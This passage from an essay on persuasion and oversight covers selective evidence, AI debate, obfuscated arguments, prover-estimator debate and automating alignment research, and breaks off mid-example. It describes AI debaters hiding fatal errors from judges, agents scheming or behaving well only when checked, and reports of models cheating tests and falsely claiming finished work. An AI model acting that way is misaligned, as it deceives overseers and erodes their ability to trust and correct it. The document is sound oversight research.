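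These models don't cover subtle errors, because they assume that whatever the seller shows is true and that the buyer can verify it. Scepticism helps a listener guess what an arguer has left out, but it doesn't help her see that a stated step is wrong.

A listener can still learn something from a weak argument. A reader's comment on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* points out that if a skilled arguer who knows the facts can offer only weak evidence that the diamond is in box B, it is probably in box A. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* gives a statistical version, in which a weak argument from a source that selects its arguments can reasonably move a listener toward the opposite conclusion. In the example of the fifty drafts, true claims practically always get at least one convincing argument, so if the best of the fifty is unconvincing, the claim is almost certainly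 false.

Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows the best case for her own side has no reason to suppose her opponent is hiding more evidence for it, so she should give his facts full weight. Selection is most dangerous when she hears only one side of an unfamiliar question. Courts deal with this by having someone argue each side, so that every piece of evidence gives one of them a motive to present it. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but less well when it has many. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) also finds that the effects of selection depend on how much persuaders compete and how wary their listeners are.

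### Stories fitted to facts that everyone knows

A persuader who hides nothing can still influence how the listener interprets the facts. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) call such an interpretation a model. A model specifies how probable the known facts would be in each possible state of the world. The persuader proposes a model after seeing the facts. The listener compares it with her default model, adopts whichever makes the facts more probable given her prior beliefs, and then updates those beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

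In their simplest example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed. She correctly assumes that the success rate stays the same throughout, and she starts out thinking that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With this prior, the forecast after S successes in K attempts is (S + 1)/(K + 2), so three successes in five give 4/7, or 57%.

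The entrepreneur wants a higher forecast, so he says that he changed after the second failure and that only the last three companies matter. Under this story, the forecast rises to 4/5 (80%). The investor checks which story fits better by averaging the probability of the exact sequence (failure, failure, success, success, success) over all the success rates she considers possible. If the rate is constant, the average is 1/60 (1.7%). If a new, independent rate applies after the second failure, she multiplies the probability of two failures, 1/3, by the probability of three successes, 1/4, and gets 1/12 (8.3%). The false story makes the sequence five times as likely as the true one does, so she adopts it.

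| Companies that count, according to the story | Probability of the record | Forecast for the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| All five (true) | 1.7% | 57% |
| Last four | 2.5% | 67% |
| Last three | 8.3% | 80% |
| Last two | 2.8% | 75% |
| Last one | 1.7% | 67% |

The false story fits better because it combines a low success rate for the failures with a high one for the successes, while a constant rate has to account for both. Even the best-fitting constant rate, 60%, gives this sequence a probability of only 3.5%.

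The investor makes two mistakes. She ignores that the entrepreneur could have put the break in any of four places and chose one after seeing the results. Averaged over all four places, a break fits the results only 2.3 times as well as no break. She also ignores how plausible the story was to begin with. If she had given a break at exactly that point a 5% chance beforehand, the fivefold better fit would raise that chance to about 21%, and her forecast would be 62%.

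Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners make both mistakes and cannot think of stories of their own. They report that the main results still hold, but more weakly, if listeners are warier of biased persuaders or average over the stories they hear. More facts don't necessarily protect the listener. With a longer record of chance results, a persuader has more points at which to claim that the underlying odds changed, which is why Schwartzstein and Sunderam expect false stories to do well in financial markets.

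The need to fit the facts also limits what a persuader can achieve. In another example, a broker wants Pat to buy into a mutual fund that did well last year. Pat thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have a high return in a given year. The probability of a high return is therefore 35%, and seeing one raises his belief that this fund is good to 43%, below the 50% he needs to invest.

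The broker could tell Pat that only good funds ever have high returns. But only 20% of funds are good, so high returns would have a probability of 20%. That is less than the 35% in Pat's own model, so he rejects the story. The broker's best story is that all good funds and 18.75% of bad ones have high returns. This gives high returns a probability of exactly 35% and raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 57%, so he invests. No story that fits as well as Pat's own can raise his belief further, because it cannot exceed 20% divided by 35%.

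Adding a second persuader doesn't reliably make the listener's beliefs more accurate. Each persuader has an incentive to offer a story that fits the facts better than the other's, and a story that makes the facts look unsurprising gives the listener little reason to change her mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competition tends to leave people close to their prior beliefs. Even an honest persuader may do better with an untrue story that fits too well but leads to the right belief. In a later paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that, for many networks, exchanging interpretations also leaves people closer to their initial beliefs.

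### Errors that add up over a long argument

An argument can also go wrong without selection, just by being long. If each of 20 steps is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For 100 steps, it is 37%. For a 100-step argument to have a 90% chance of containing no error, each step must be about 99.9% reliable.

Whether errors are independent matters less here than it did for the drafts, at least for short arguments. The whole argument would be right 99% of the time if the errors in the 20 steps always occurred together, and 80% of the time if they never did. For 100 steps, the corresponding figures are 99% and zero, so a reader needs to know whether the errors have a common cause before trusting a long argument.

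The same arithmetic makes a long argument hard to check. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a checker who examines ten at random has a 10% chance of finding the error, even if she recognises every error she examines. If she initially thought the argument equally likely to contain no error or exactly one, finding ten correct steps should raise her confidence that it contains none only from 50% to 53%.

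### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Debate is a proposed method of oversight that should need far fewer checks. One AI system gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few smaller claims. A second system attacks one of these claims, the first breaks that claim down further, and so on until the disputed claim is small enough for a human judge to check. If every claim splits in two, an opponent who knows where the error is in a 1,024-step argument can lead the judge to it in ten choices. The early theory of debate showed that a judge with modest computing power could supervise far more capable debaters this way, as long as the debaters had unlimited computing power.

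In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, when they tested debate with human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

One of their illustrations uses a number several hundred digits long, which is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Barnes and Christiano have him divide the possible factors into two ranges, but a hundred work the same way:

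1. He divides every number that could be the smaller factor into 100 ranges, chosen so that each seems equally likely to contain it, and claims that none of them does. Exactly one of the 100 claims is false.
2. The honest debater has run the quick test, so she knows that one of them is false. But she has no idea which, and gives each a 99% chance of being true.
3. If she attacks the claim about range 37, she is attacking something she herself thinks is almost certainly true. Ninety-nine times out of 100 the range has no factor in it, so the dishonest debater can defend the claim all the way down and win.
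4. If she says instead that one of the 100 claims is false but she can't tell which, she has given the judge no particular claim to check.

A dishonest opponent can also give the last reply to a correct argument with 100 steps. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says errors are unlikely enough that she can trust it, and another who says it probably contains an error. She can rarely tell the cases apart by checking a step, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct too.

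The honest debater can counter the argument but not invalidate it. Moore was in the same position with the sceptic, but the debater also has to persuade a judge who doesn't share her grounds for rejecting the conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building an obfuscated argument for any false claim F without relying on large numbers. The arguer picks an unrelated statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then argues for F in two steps, "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one step is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Anyone who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which step to attack. The arguer then defends each step with two more, built in the same way around another uncertain statement. A true step is supported by two true steps, and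 the false step by one true and one false. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, exactly one of them false, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one. The arguer doesn't need to know where the error is, or even that F is false.

The natural defence is to learn to recognise and reject such arguments. Barnes and Christiano think this might work for the factoring example, because the honest debater could explain that nobody can find factors quickly, whereas an error in a short proof that the quick test works would be easy to find. But in the physics questions they studied, they could always build obfuscated arguments that looked no different from honest ones. An experienced physicist may feel that an opponent's approach is needlessly messy but might be unable to justify that feeling to a judge who has not solved hundreds of similar problems.

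Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find an error whenever its conclusion is false. This requires the argument to be either small or robust, meaning that its conclusion is false only if many steps are wrong. For example, if a false conclusion requires errors in at least 30 of 100 steps, checking ten random steps of an argument with a false conclusion gives about a 98% chance of finding an error. They doubt that many important decisions have arguments of either kind.

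In complexity theory terms, debaters with unlimited computing power could help a judge with any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano expect that realistic debaters could help only with problems in the class MA, roughly those whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check in full.

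### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed formal reply, which changes who has to find the error. A prover still gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims, but her opponent, the estimator, no longer has to attack any of them and only says how probable each one is. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The two debaters repeat this process on the subclaim she picked, until a human judges the last one.

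Let p be the estimator's probability for the current claim, and let a be the prover's verdict on it: +1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. The prover breaks the claim down and the estimator gives new probabilities for the parts. A random draw from these settles which parts count as true, and therefore whether the claim comes out true (v = 1) or false (v = 0). The prover receives

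weight × a × (v − p)

and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, human judgement supplies v. If the estimator said 90% for a claim and his probabilities for its parts make it true only 60% of the time, a prover who said "too high" gains 0.3 times the weight on average. The prover also gets a small payment at the start if her answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

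In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true while also holding that exactly one is false, which makes the prover's conclusion false. A prover who picks a range blindly and says the estimate for it is too low gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. She can't profit because she doesn't know where the error lies, the same ignorance that protected her in ordinary debate.

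The drawback is that the estimator can also cast doubt on a correct argument. An honest prover can win reliably only if small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρ × ε of changing.

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, in a case where two-thirds of them do. The claim would fail only if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, were wrong. A 25% doubt about each favourable study could therefore at worst add up to certainty that the claim is false, which makes ρ equal to 4. A 1% doubt about each study can cast at most a 4% doubt on the conclusion, however many studies there are. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is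 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

Under the theorem, a prover who knows the answers to all the subclaims can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question against any estimator, provided the argument is stable with a given ρ. Here d is the depth of the breakdown, so if ρ = 4 and d = 3, the payoff is at least 1/256. For any prover, even a dishonest one, some estimator can limit her average payoff in this example to 1/256 times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that he can shrink by computing more. A prover who is right 60% of the time therefore gets little more than 0.6/256, so training that rewards these payoffs favours correct answers.

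The second half doesn't need stability. Even if a prover uses a fragile argument, an honest estimator can stop her from profiting by a false answer. But the method can't reward some true answers, because a prover who knows that a claim is true but has only fragile arguments for it loses just as a liar would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. Mathematical claims are often fragile in this sense, so they suggest that debaters might have to support them with proofs that a computer can verify, and keep prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

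The computation the estimator needs is a further limit, because the bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the 100 ranges would have to come a few at a time over several rounds. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs the correct answers. It is an open question whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. The guarantee also concerns average payoffs, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular debate.

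An earlier preprint of the paper contained a subtle error in its definition of stability, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who have since joined as co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

### What it costs to make a claim and to refute it

Writing down the 100 ranges takes minutes, but refuting the claim about the right one would require factoring a number that nobody knows how to factor. The gap is still large in less extreme cases. If an author writes a step in one minute and a checker needs ten minutes to verify it, a 100-step argument takes under two hours to write. If one step is wrong, a checker who works through the steps in random order will need more than eight hours on average to find it. Confirming that an argument of this length has no errors takes nearly 17 hours.

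The person refuting an argument can also have the advantage. Anyone who already knows one of the secret primes needs only one division to disprove the claim that the number is prime. Likewise, the two-horse case is enough to refute the proof that all horses are the same colour. Refuting takes a lot of work mainly when a checker has to search for the error.

Deceiving a good checker also takes effort. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) notes that relatively few economic studies of persuasion have looked at the effort needed to produce persuasive messages, and uses complexity theory to analyse it. In the example of the drafts, an author needs 20 attempts on average to fool a checker who falls for 5% of false arguments, and 1,000 to fool one who falls for 0.1%. A better checker therefore makes deception more work, though an author who can have a language model write the drafts can produce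 a thousand with little effort.

A rule can also shift work from the judge to the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier form of debate in which debaters must write out the complete argument in terms a human can judge. A system that submits a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, so that the documentation answers any plausible objection. This prevents obfuscation, but honest debaters must do the extra work too. The rule would also exclude claims that an expert could not prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time, and Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of such claims.

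## Arguments about whether obvious or subtle errors matter more for oversight

Escaped errors, the ones that remain after checking, do most of the damage in an AI system's work. How common they are depends on how often the system errs and on how many of its errors the checker finds:

escaped errors = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a system makes an error in 10% of its tasks and checkers catch 80% of those errors, leaving errors in 2% of its finished work. A newer system makes an error in only 4% of its tasks, but checkers catch only 30% of those errors, leaving errors in 2.8% of its finished work. Over 1,000 tasks, the newer system makes 60 fewer errors, but checkers miss 8 more.

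The newer system may still be the better choice, because someone has to correct each error that is caught. The older system needs 80 corrections per 1,000 tasks and the newer one only 12, so the newer system saves 68 corrections but lets 8 more errors escape. It is better overall if an escaped error is less than 8.5 times as bad as having to make a correction. If a correction takes an hour, the newer system is preferable for drafting routine letters, where a missed mistake might waste an afternoon, but not for calculating drug doses.

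This assumes that escaped errors are equally harmful in both cases. Leaving aside the work of correcting errors, the newer system is also preferable if its escaped errors do less than 71% (20/28) as much harm on average. Its users could also spend the hours they save on more careful checking. If that raises the detection rate from 30% to 50%, 2.0% of the finished work contains an error, the same as with the older system.

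### Why the detection rate falls

Suppose careful checkers catch 95% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, while less careful checkers catch 50% and 10%. The table gives the number of errors per 1,000 tasks.

| System and checkers | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, careful checkers | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| Newer system, careful checkers | 20 | 20 | 58% | 17 |
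| Newer system with more subtle errors, careful checkers | 5 | 35 | 29% | 28 |
| Newer system, less careful checkers | 20 | 20 | 30% | 28 |

In the second row, the detection rate falls from 80% to 58%, but fewer errors escape. The detection rate can fall because developers removed the errors that were easiest to catch, so a fall is not in itself a bad sign. If a system makes fewer obvious errors but more errors escape, either it must be making more subtle errors than before or the checkers must have become worse at finding them. The last two rows have almost the same totals, but one requires a change to the system and the other a change in how people check it.

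### Do obvious errors matter if someone catches them?

The second row has 60 fewer obvious errors than the first, but only 3 of those would have escaped detection. Removing the 20 subtle errors instead would have kept 16 errors out of the finished work. At these detection rates, preventing one subtle error helps as much as preventing 16 obvious ones, so a developer with limited time should usually work on the subtle ones.

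That reasoning fails if nobody checks the work before it can do damage. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions on its own, might delete the wrong folder, and its owner would notice at once but too late to prevent the deletion. Obvious errors can also make up most of the errors that checkers miss if they are common enough. If careful checkers miss 5% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones, then with 800 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, they would miss 40 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones.

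Obvious errors can also be useful as warnings. A reader who finds a wrong sum on page 2 of a report has reason to read page 3 more carefully, because whatever caused the first mistake may have caused others. Suppose half of all reports come from careful work and half from careless work. Careful reports have a 5% chance of containing an obvious error and a 10% chance of containing a subtle one. For careless reports, the chances are 60% and 50%. Before anyone reads it, a report has a 30% chance of containing a subtle error. If the reader finds an obvious error, the report is probably careless, and the chance of a subtle error rises to 47%. If there is no obvious error, it falls to 22%.

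On these figures, readers are right to find a clean report reassuring. But suppose developers train the system until only 1% of its reports contain an obvious error, whether the work behind them was careful or careless, and the subtle errors remain. A clean report is then no evidence of careful work, and its chance of containing a subtle error returns to 30%. A reader used to the old system will still put it at 22% and may check less thoroughly, as in the last row of the table. This is the best argument that the absence of obvious errors is dangerous, but it doesn't show that developers should leave them in. Planted errors might keep checkers alert with fewer drawbacks.

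### The objection that AI ability is uneven

The warning argument works well for people because their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus. But an AI system may prove a difficult theorem and then miscount the letters in a word, so a blunder on an easy task is much weaker evidence about its work on a hard one. In the example, suppose obvious errors appear in 20% of careful reports and 30% of careless ones. Finding an obvious error then raises the chance of a subtle one only from 30% to 34%.

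How much the objection matters depends on the blunder. A miscounted word is poor evidence of how well a system does statistics. But if the system reports that a program passed its tests when it never ran them, the reader has reason to doubt every other claim in the report that she can't check. If a system's abilities are uneven, success at a hard task is also weak evidence that it can do easy ones, so she still has to check the simple steps of a brilliant proof.

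Researchers can measure how well performance on one kind of task predicts performance on another. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can judge answers only at the first two. Training a system on level 1 and testing it on level 2 gives some evidence about how it will do on level 3. Carlsmith notes that this doesn't work if the system is deliberately manipulating the evidence, for instance by behaving well only where people can check.

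### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed argument for worrying about subtle errors. It examines plans to have AI agents take over research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Each generation of agents would help to estimate the probability that the next is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The paper calls this estimate an overall safety assessment. If it is high enough, developers would release the next generation, which would then help to assess the one after.

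Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be confidently wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, because alignment research includes many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they can't say exactly how. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

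One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about a system that is too dangerous to test directly. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster, so they test its honesty in artificial situations or study weaker systems, then judge how far the results carry over. Scientists have often made such judgments badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. They could correct the mistake because they kept testing their ideas. If an overoptimistic safety assessment leads to the release of a dangerous AI system, researchers may have no chance to correct it.

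Human researchers make undetected errors in these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AI agents may be harder to find:

1. Training for approval removes the errors that human judges notice, so the remaining ones are mostly of the kind that judges miss.
2. AI agents make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the system under test that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.
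3. Agents with the same internal numbers and the same training data tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people.
4. Agents can produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to read faster and makes it harder to see how the findings depend on one another.
5. Making very capable systems safe may require arguments that no human can follow.

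Approval training can make subtle errors a larger share of the total without increasing the number of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose it removes 90% of the older system's obvious errors and none of its subtle ones, leaving 8 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Subtle errors now make up 71% of the total instead of 20%, but the total number of errors that escape review falls from 20 to about 16. That number could rise if training also taught the system new ways to make errors look right. It could also rise if the system produced more work. With ten times as much work, about 164 errors would escape even if the reviewers were as careful as before.

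Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research could end up with more errors than human research after review, but they don't compare how many errors reviewers miss in each. They also grant that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. For example, they cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that current systems sometimes misreport their work, but they can't show how often misreporting goes undetected, because the developers chose tasks on which any claim of success had to be false.

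### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong when none of the papers it relies on contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next generation of agents isn't scheming. All ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and each may state its uncertainty correctly. The mistake is combining them as if their uncertainties were unrelated.

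Suppose each paper rests on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, the paper's method always detects a scheming agent. If it is false, the method clears every agent. Before reading the papers, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming, and then finds that all ten papers clear it.

If the ten assumptions are different and independent, a scheming agent could get past all ten only if every one of them were false. The chance of that is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion, and the assessor can practically rule out scheming. But if all ten papers share one assumption, a scheming agent gets past all of them 5% of the time. The probability that the agent is scheming is then

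(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) = 1.2%

The first paper alone would have lowered the probability to 1.2%, so the other nine added nothing. An eleventh paper with the same assumption would also add nothing, but a single paper with an independent assumption, equally likely to be false, would lower the probability to about 0.06%. An assessor should therefore look for an assumption that would invalidate all the papers if it were false, and then for evidence that doesn't depend on it.

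Accounting for a shared assumption is easy when everyone knows about it, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about unknown ones, which can come from the agents' common training, from biases that human reviewers share, or from the methods of the whole field. An assessor could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to work out, but she would then have to trust the agent's choice. Shared errors also have an advantage that the argument leaves out, because someone who finds one in one paper knows what to look for in the others.

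### Is judging work easier than producing it?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people can supervise systems that produce better work than they can, because judging work is much easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly. Leike thinks the same is true of much ordinary work. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build.

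His most interesting example is NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. In an experiment where separate committees reviewed the same papers, they made the same decision on 77% of them. That is only modestly better than chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decision was right, because it still counts as agreement when both committees miss the same subtle error and accept the paper.

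Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the work on obfuscated arguments, also thinks that checking is much easier than doing in almost every area of research and development. He points out that a checker can refuse whatever she can't judge. If she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and can't tell whether the one she gets is high enough, she can ask for a higher one. She would reject some good work this way, but that may not matter when an AI system can produce more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are good, and a very strict checker accepts 5% of the good ones and 0.1% of the bad ones. She ends up with about six proposals, five of them good. But she has to recognize which proposals she can't judge, and she often can't do that when the errors are subtle.

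The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with Christiano about how easy checking is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers things he has bought for his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He believes that if he studied any of them closely, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to have fixed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects alignment research by AI systems to go wrong in the same way, because the people who order it don't know what to look for. He still gives a significant probability to delegating most of the work successfully.

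Wentworth's evidence is weak because he reports only an expectation about his possessions, not the results of studying them. A commenter on the essay had the opposite experience, and usually learned about clever features of popular products that he hadn't appreciated. A refrigerator with an unnoticed fault can also be worth buying. Wentworth's argument is strongest for products in which one unnoticed fault can ruin everything.

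Wentworth has also argued that only a small fraction of the possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals are good, so a search for documents that look good will mostly find bad ones. Christiano replied that this argument would apply equally to human authors, and to any judge who wasn't nearly perfect, however skilled. This is a good reply, because we can't learn which documents an author is likely to write by counting the possible ones, and often the easiest way to write a convincing proof is to write a correct one. Leike doubted that people without AI assistance could reliably avoid accepting bad alignment proposals, but hoped that people with it could.

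Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that checking will fail for the plans that matter most. He compares it to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. That person could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws he doesn't know. People could fully predict a plan's effects only if it came from a system much weaker than the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. But his argument is about checking a plan from its description. If the man switched the machine on, he would feel the cold air, although he wouldn't learn whether it leaks a poisonous gas.

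Both sides accept that deception makes checking harder. One of Leike's examples is a malicious system that plants a hidden flaw in another system by controlling the random numbers used to train it. A reviewer who doesn't know the trick would miss the flaw. Christiano answers that a security hole in a program may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so other AI systems can do the searching. Obfuscated arguments are an exception, because nobody can point to the flaw. Even with ordinary programs, confirming and fixing some holes doesn't prove that none remain.

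Much of the disagreement is about how many mistakes people can safely miss. Suppose a checker has a 30% chance of catching each bad piece of work. If a system submits ten bad pieces and the chances are independent, she will catch at least one 97% of the time. That may be enough to find out that the system is unreliable and retrain it. But if the first bad piece could cause a catastrophe, the 70% chance of missing it matters most. Christiano thinks a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for much delegation, while Yudkowsky thinks that with sufficiently dangerous systems people have to get it right the first time.

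### Carlsmith's answer by type of research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts the next word. In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, researchers can settle disputes with experiments or proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only judge the work by thinking and arguing about it, at least until after they have to decide. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions.

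He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual research, where disagreements often last for centuries. Much alignment research is experimental, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the conceptual part. One of his suggestions is to write philosophical arguments with deliberate subtle mistakes, find people who can't detect them, and see whether various kinds of AI assistance help them.

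A checker can learn from how someone produced a piece of work, as well as from the work itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who reviews an employee's code well enough to catch honest mistakes, but not bugs that the employee hid on purpose. Her review may be good enough if she has good evidence that the employee isn't trying to deceive her. Such evidence is harder to get for AI systems. People can study a system's behaviour and internal workings, but they can't assume that it is trying to do good research, as they often can with a colleague.

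Carlsmith accepts that combining many findings into a safety assessment is at least partly conceptual work, which is the kind of work where Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst mistakes. They disagree more about how far experiments can help. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine search for dangerous behaviour requires judgement about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the agent did. If AI systems make those judgements badly, running more experiments could repeat the same error. Carlsmith's plan would work better if researchers could often compare the results with answers they already knew.

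### When a later test can replace judgement

Sometimes people can test an argument's conclusion without having to find the flaw in the argument. If an AI system argues that a new chip design is faster, engineers can build the chip and time it. They will then know whether it is faster, even if they never discover that step 14 of the argument was wrong. If a test catches 90% of the 28 errors that escaped the newer system's checkers, about 3 remain, without any improvement in the checkers.

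Testing works only if the test measures what people care about and people can recover from a failure. A chip that is too slow wastes money, but the engineers can try again. Running code that might contain an attack, however, could set off the attack. Leike suggests that rewriting such code from scratch might then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Carlsmith similarly says that developers can try again after a failed attempt to train a more capable system, but may not be able to after a mistaken safety case. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that developers can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by measures such as revenue, but have only fallible human judgement for alignment.

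A passed test covers only the conditions tested. Testing the proof about horses with five horses would have found nothing wrong, and a scheming system might behave well in every test it recognised. A failed test may also reveal little about where the error was. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one comment describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. When it fails, no worker can tell from the failure whether his part caused it.

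If testing an AI's conclusion is too dangerous, researchers may still be able to test how well people check its arguments. Carlsmith suggests taking recent results in string theory that an AI system has never seen, and asking physicists from other fields to reproduce them with its help. Specialists already know the answers, so they can see how often the non-specialists accept a wrong one.

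## Experiments on whether intelligence protects against bad reasoning

A listener who can't find the flaw in an argument may trust it because the person making it is clever. This is sensible if clever people mostly use their ability to find the truth, but less so if they use it to defend what they already believe, or if listeners mistake the outward signs of ability for good reasoning. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, but mostly with ordinary volunteers and tasks that take a few minutes, so their results are much weaker evidence about an exceptional person who spends years building a long argument.

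### Seeing bias in other people

People tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) tested whether cleverer people have a smaller blind spot. The researchers described well-known biases to participants, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and asked how prone they and other people were to each one. Most participants thought they were less prone than others, and those with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots.

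Intelligent people's larger blind spot, meaning their stronger tendency to see themselves as less biased than others, isn't necessarily a mistake, because they do avoid some of these biases more often. But participants without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases than those with one.

One explanation is that people look for bias in their own thoughts and don't find it, because bias works mostly outside awareness. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* gives this as part of the reason even seven-year-olds rate other children as more likely than themselves to act in biased ways. Scientific training doesn't seem to remove the blind spot. In a survey reported in *Biases in ecological research*, scientists rated the risk of bias much lower in their own studies than in other people's, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones.

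Myside bias is the tendency to produce and judge evidence in favour of one's existing opinions. In experiments with more than 1,200 people, Stanovich and West (2008) found that participants rated arguments for their own side more highly, and that those with higher cognitive ability showed this bias just as much. Stanovich and West also told American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. When the car was American and the question was whether Germany should ban it, about 51% were in favour.

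Even a willingness to consider other views seems to help very little. For 25 years, Stanovich and Maggie Toplak have studied "actively open-minded thinking", which they measure with a questionnaire. *Metareasoning* explains that people with high scores do well on most tests of rational thinking but don't show less myside bias, the bias that the scores should predict best. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites a similar result from Macpherson and Stanovich, who found that open-mindedness was unrelated to how many arguments people produced for and against their own opinions.

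These studies measure bias rather than accuracy. An intelligent person who favours her own side as much as others do may still be right more often, because she makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. But her intelligence is no reason to expect that she has considered the opposing arguments fairly.

### Skin cream and gun control

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, the law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested whether the most able people are the most polarized on politically charged questions. They ran an online experiment in 2013 with 1,111 American adults, who each took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then interpreted the results of one made-up study.

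In one version, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses the four numbers below to illustrate this kind of problem, though its example is about crime.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 16% |

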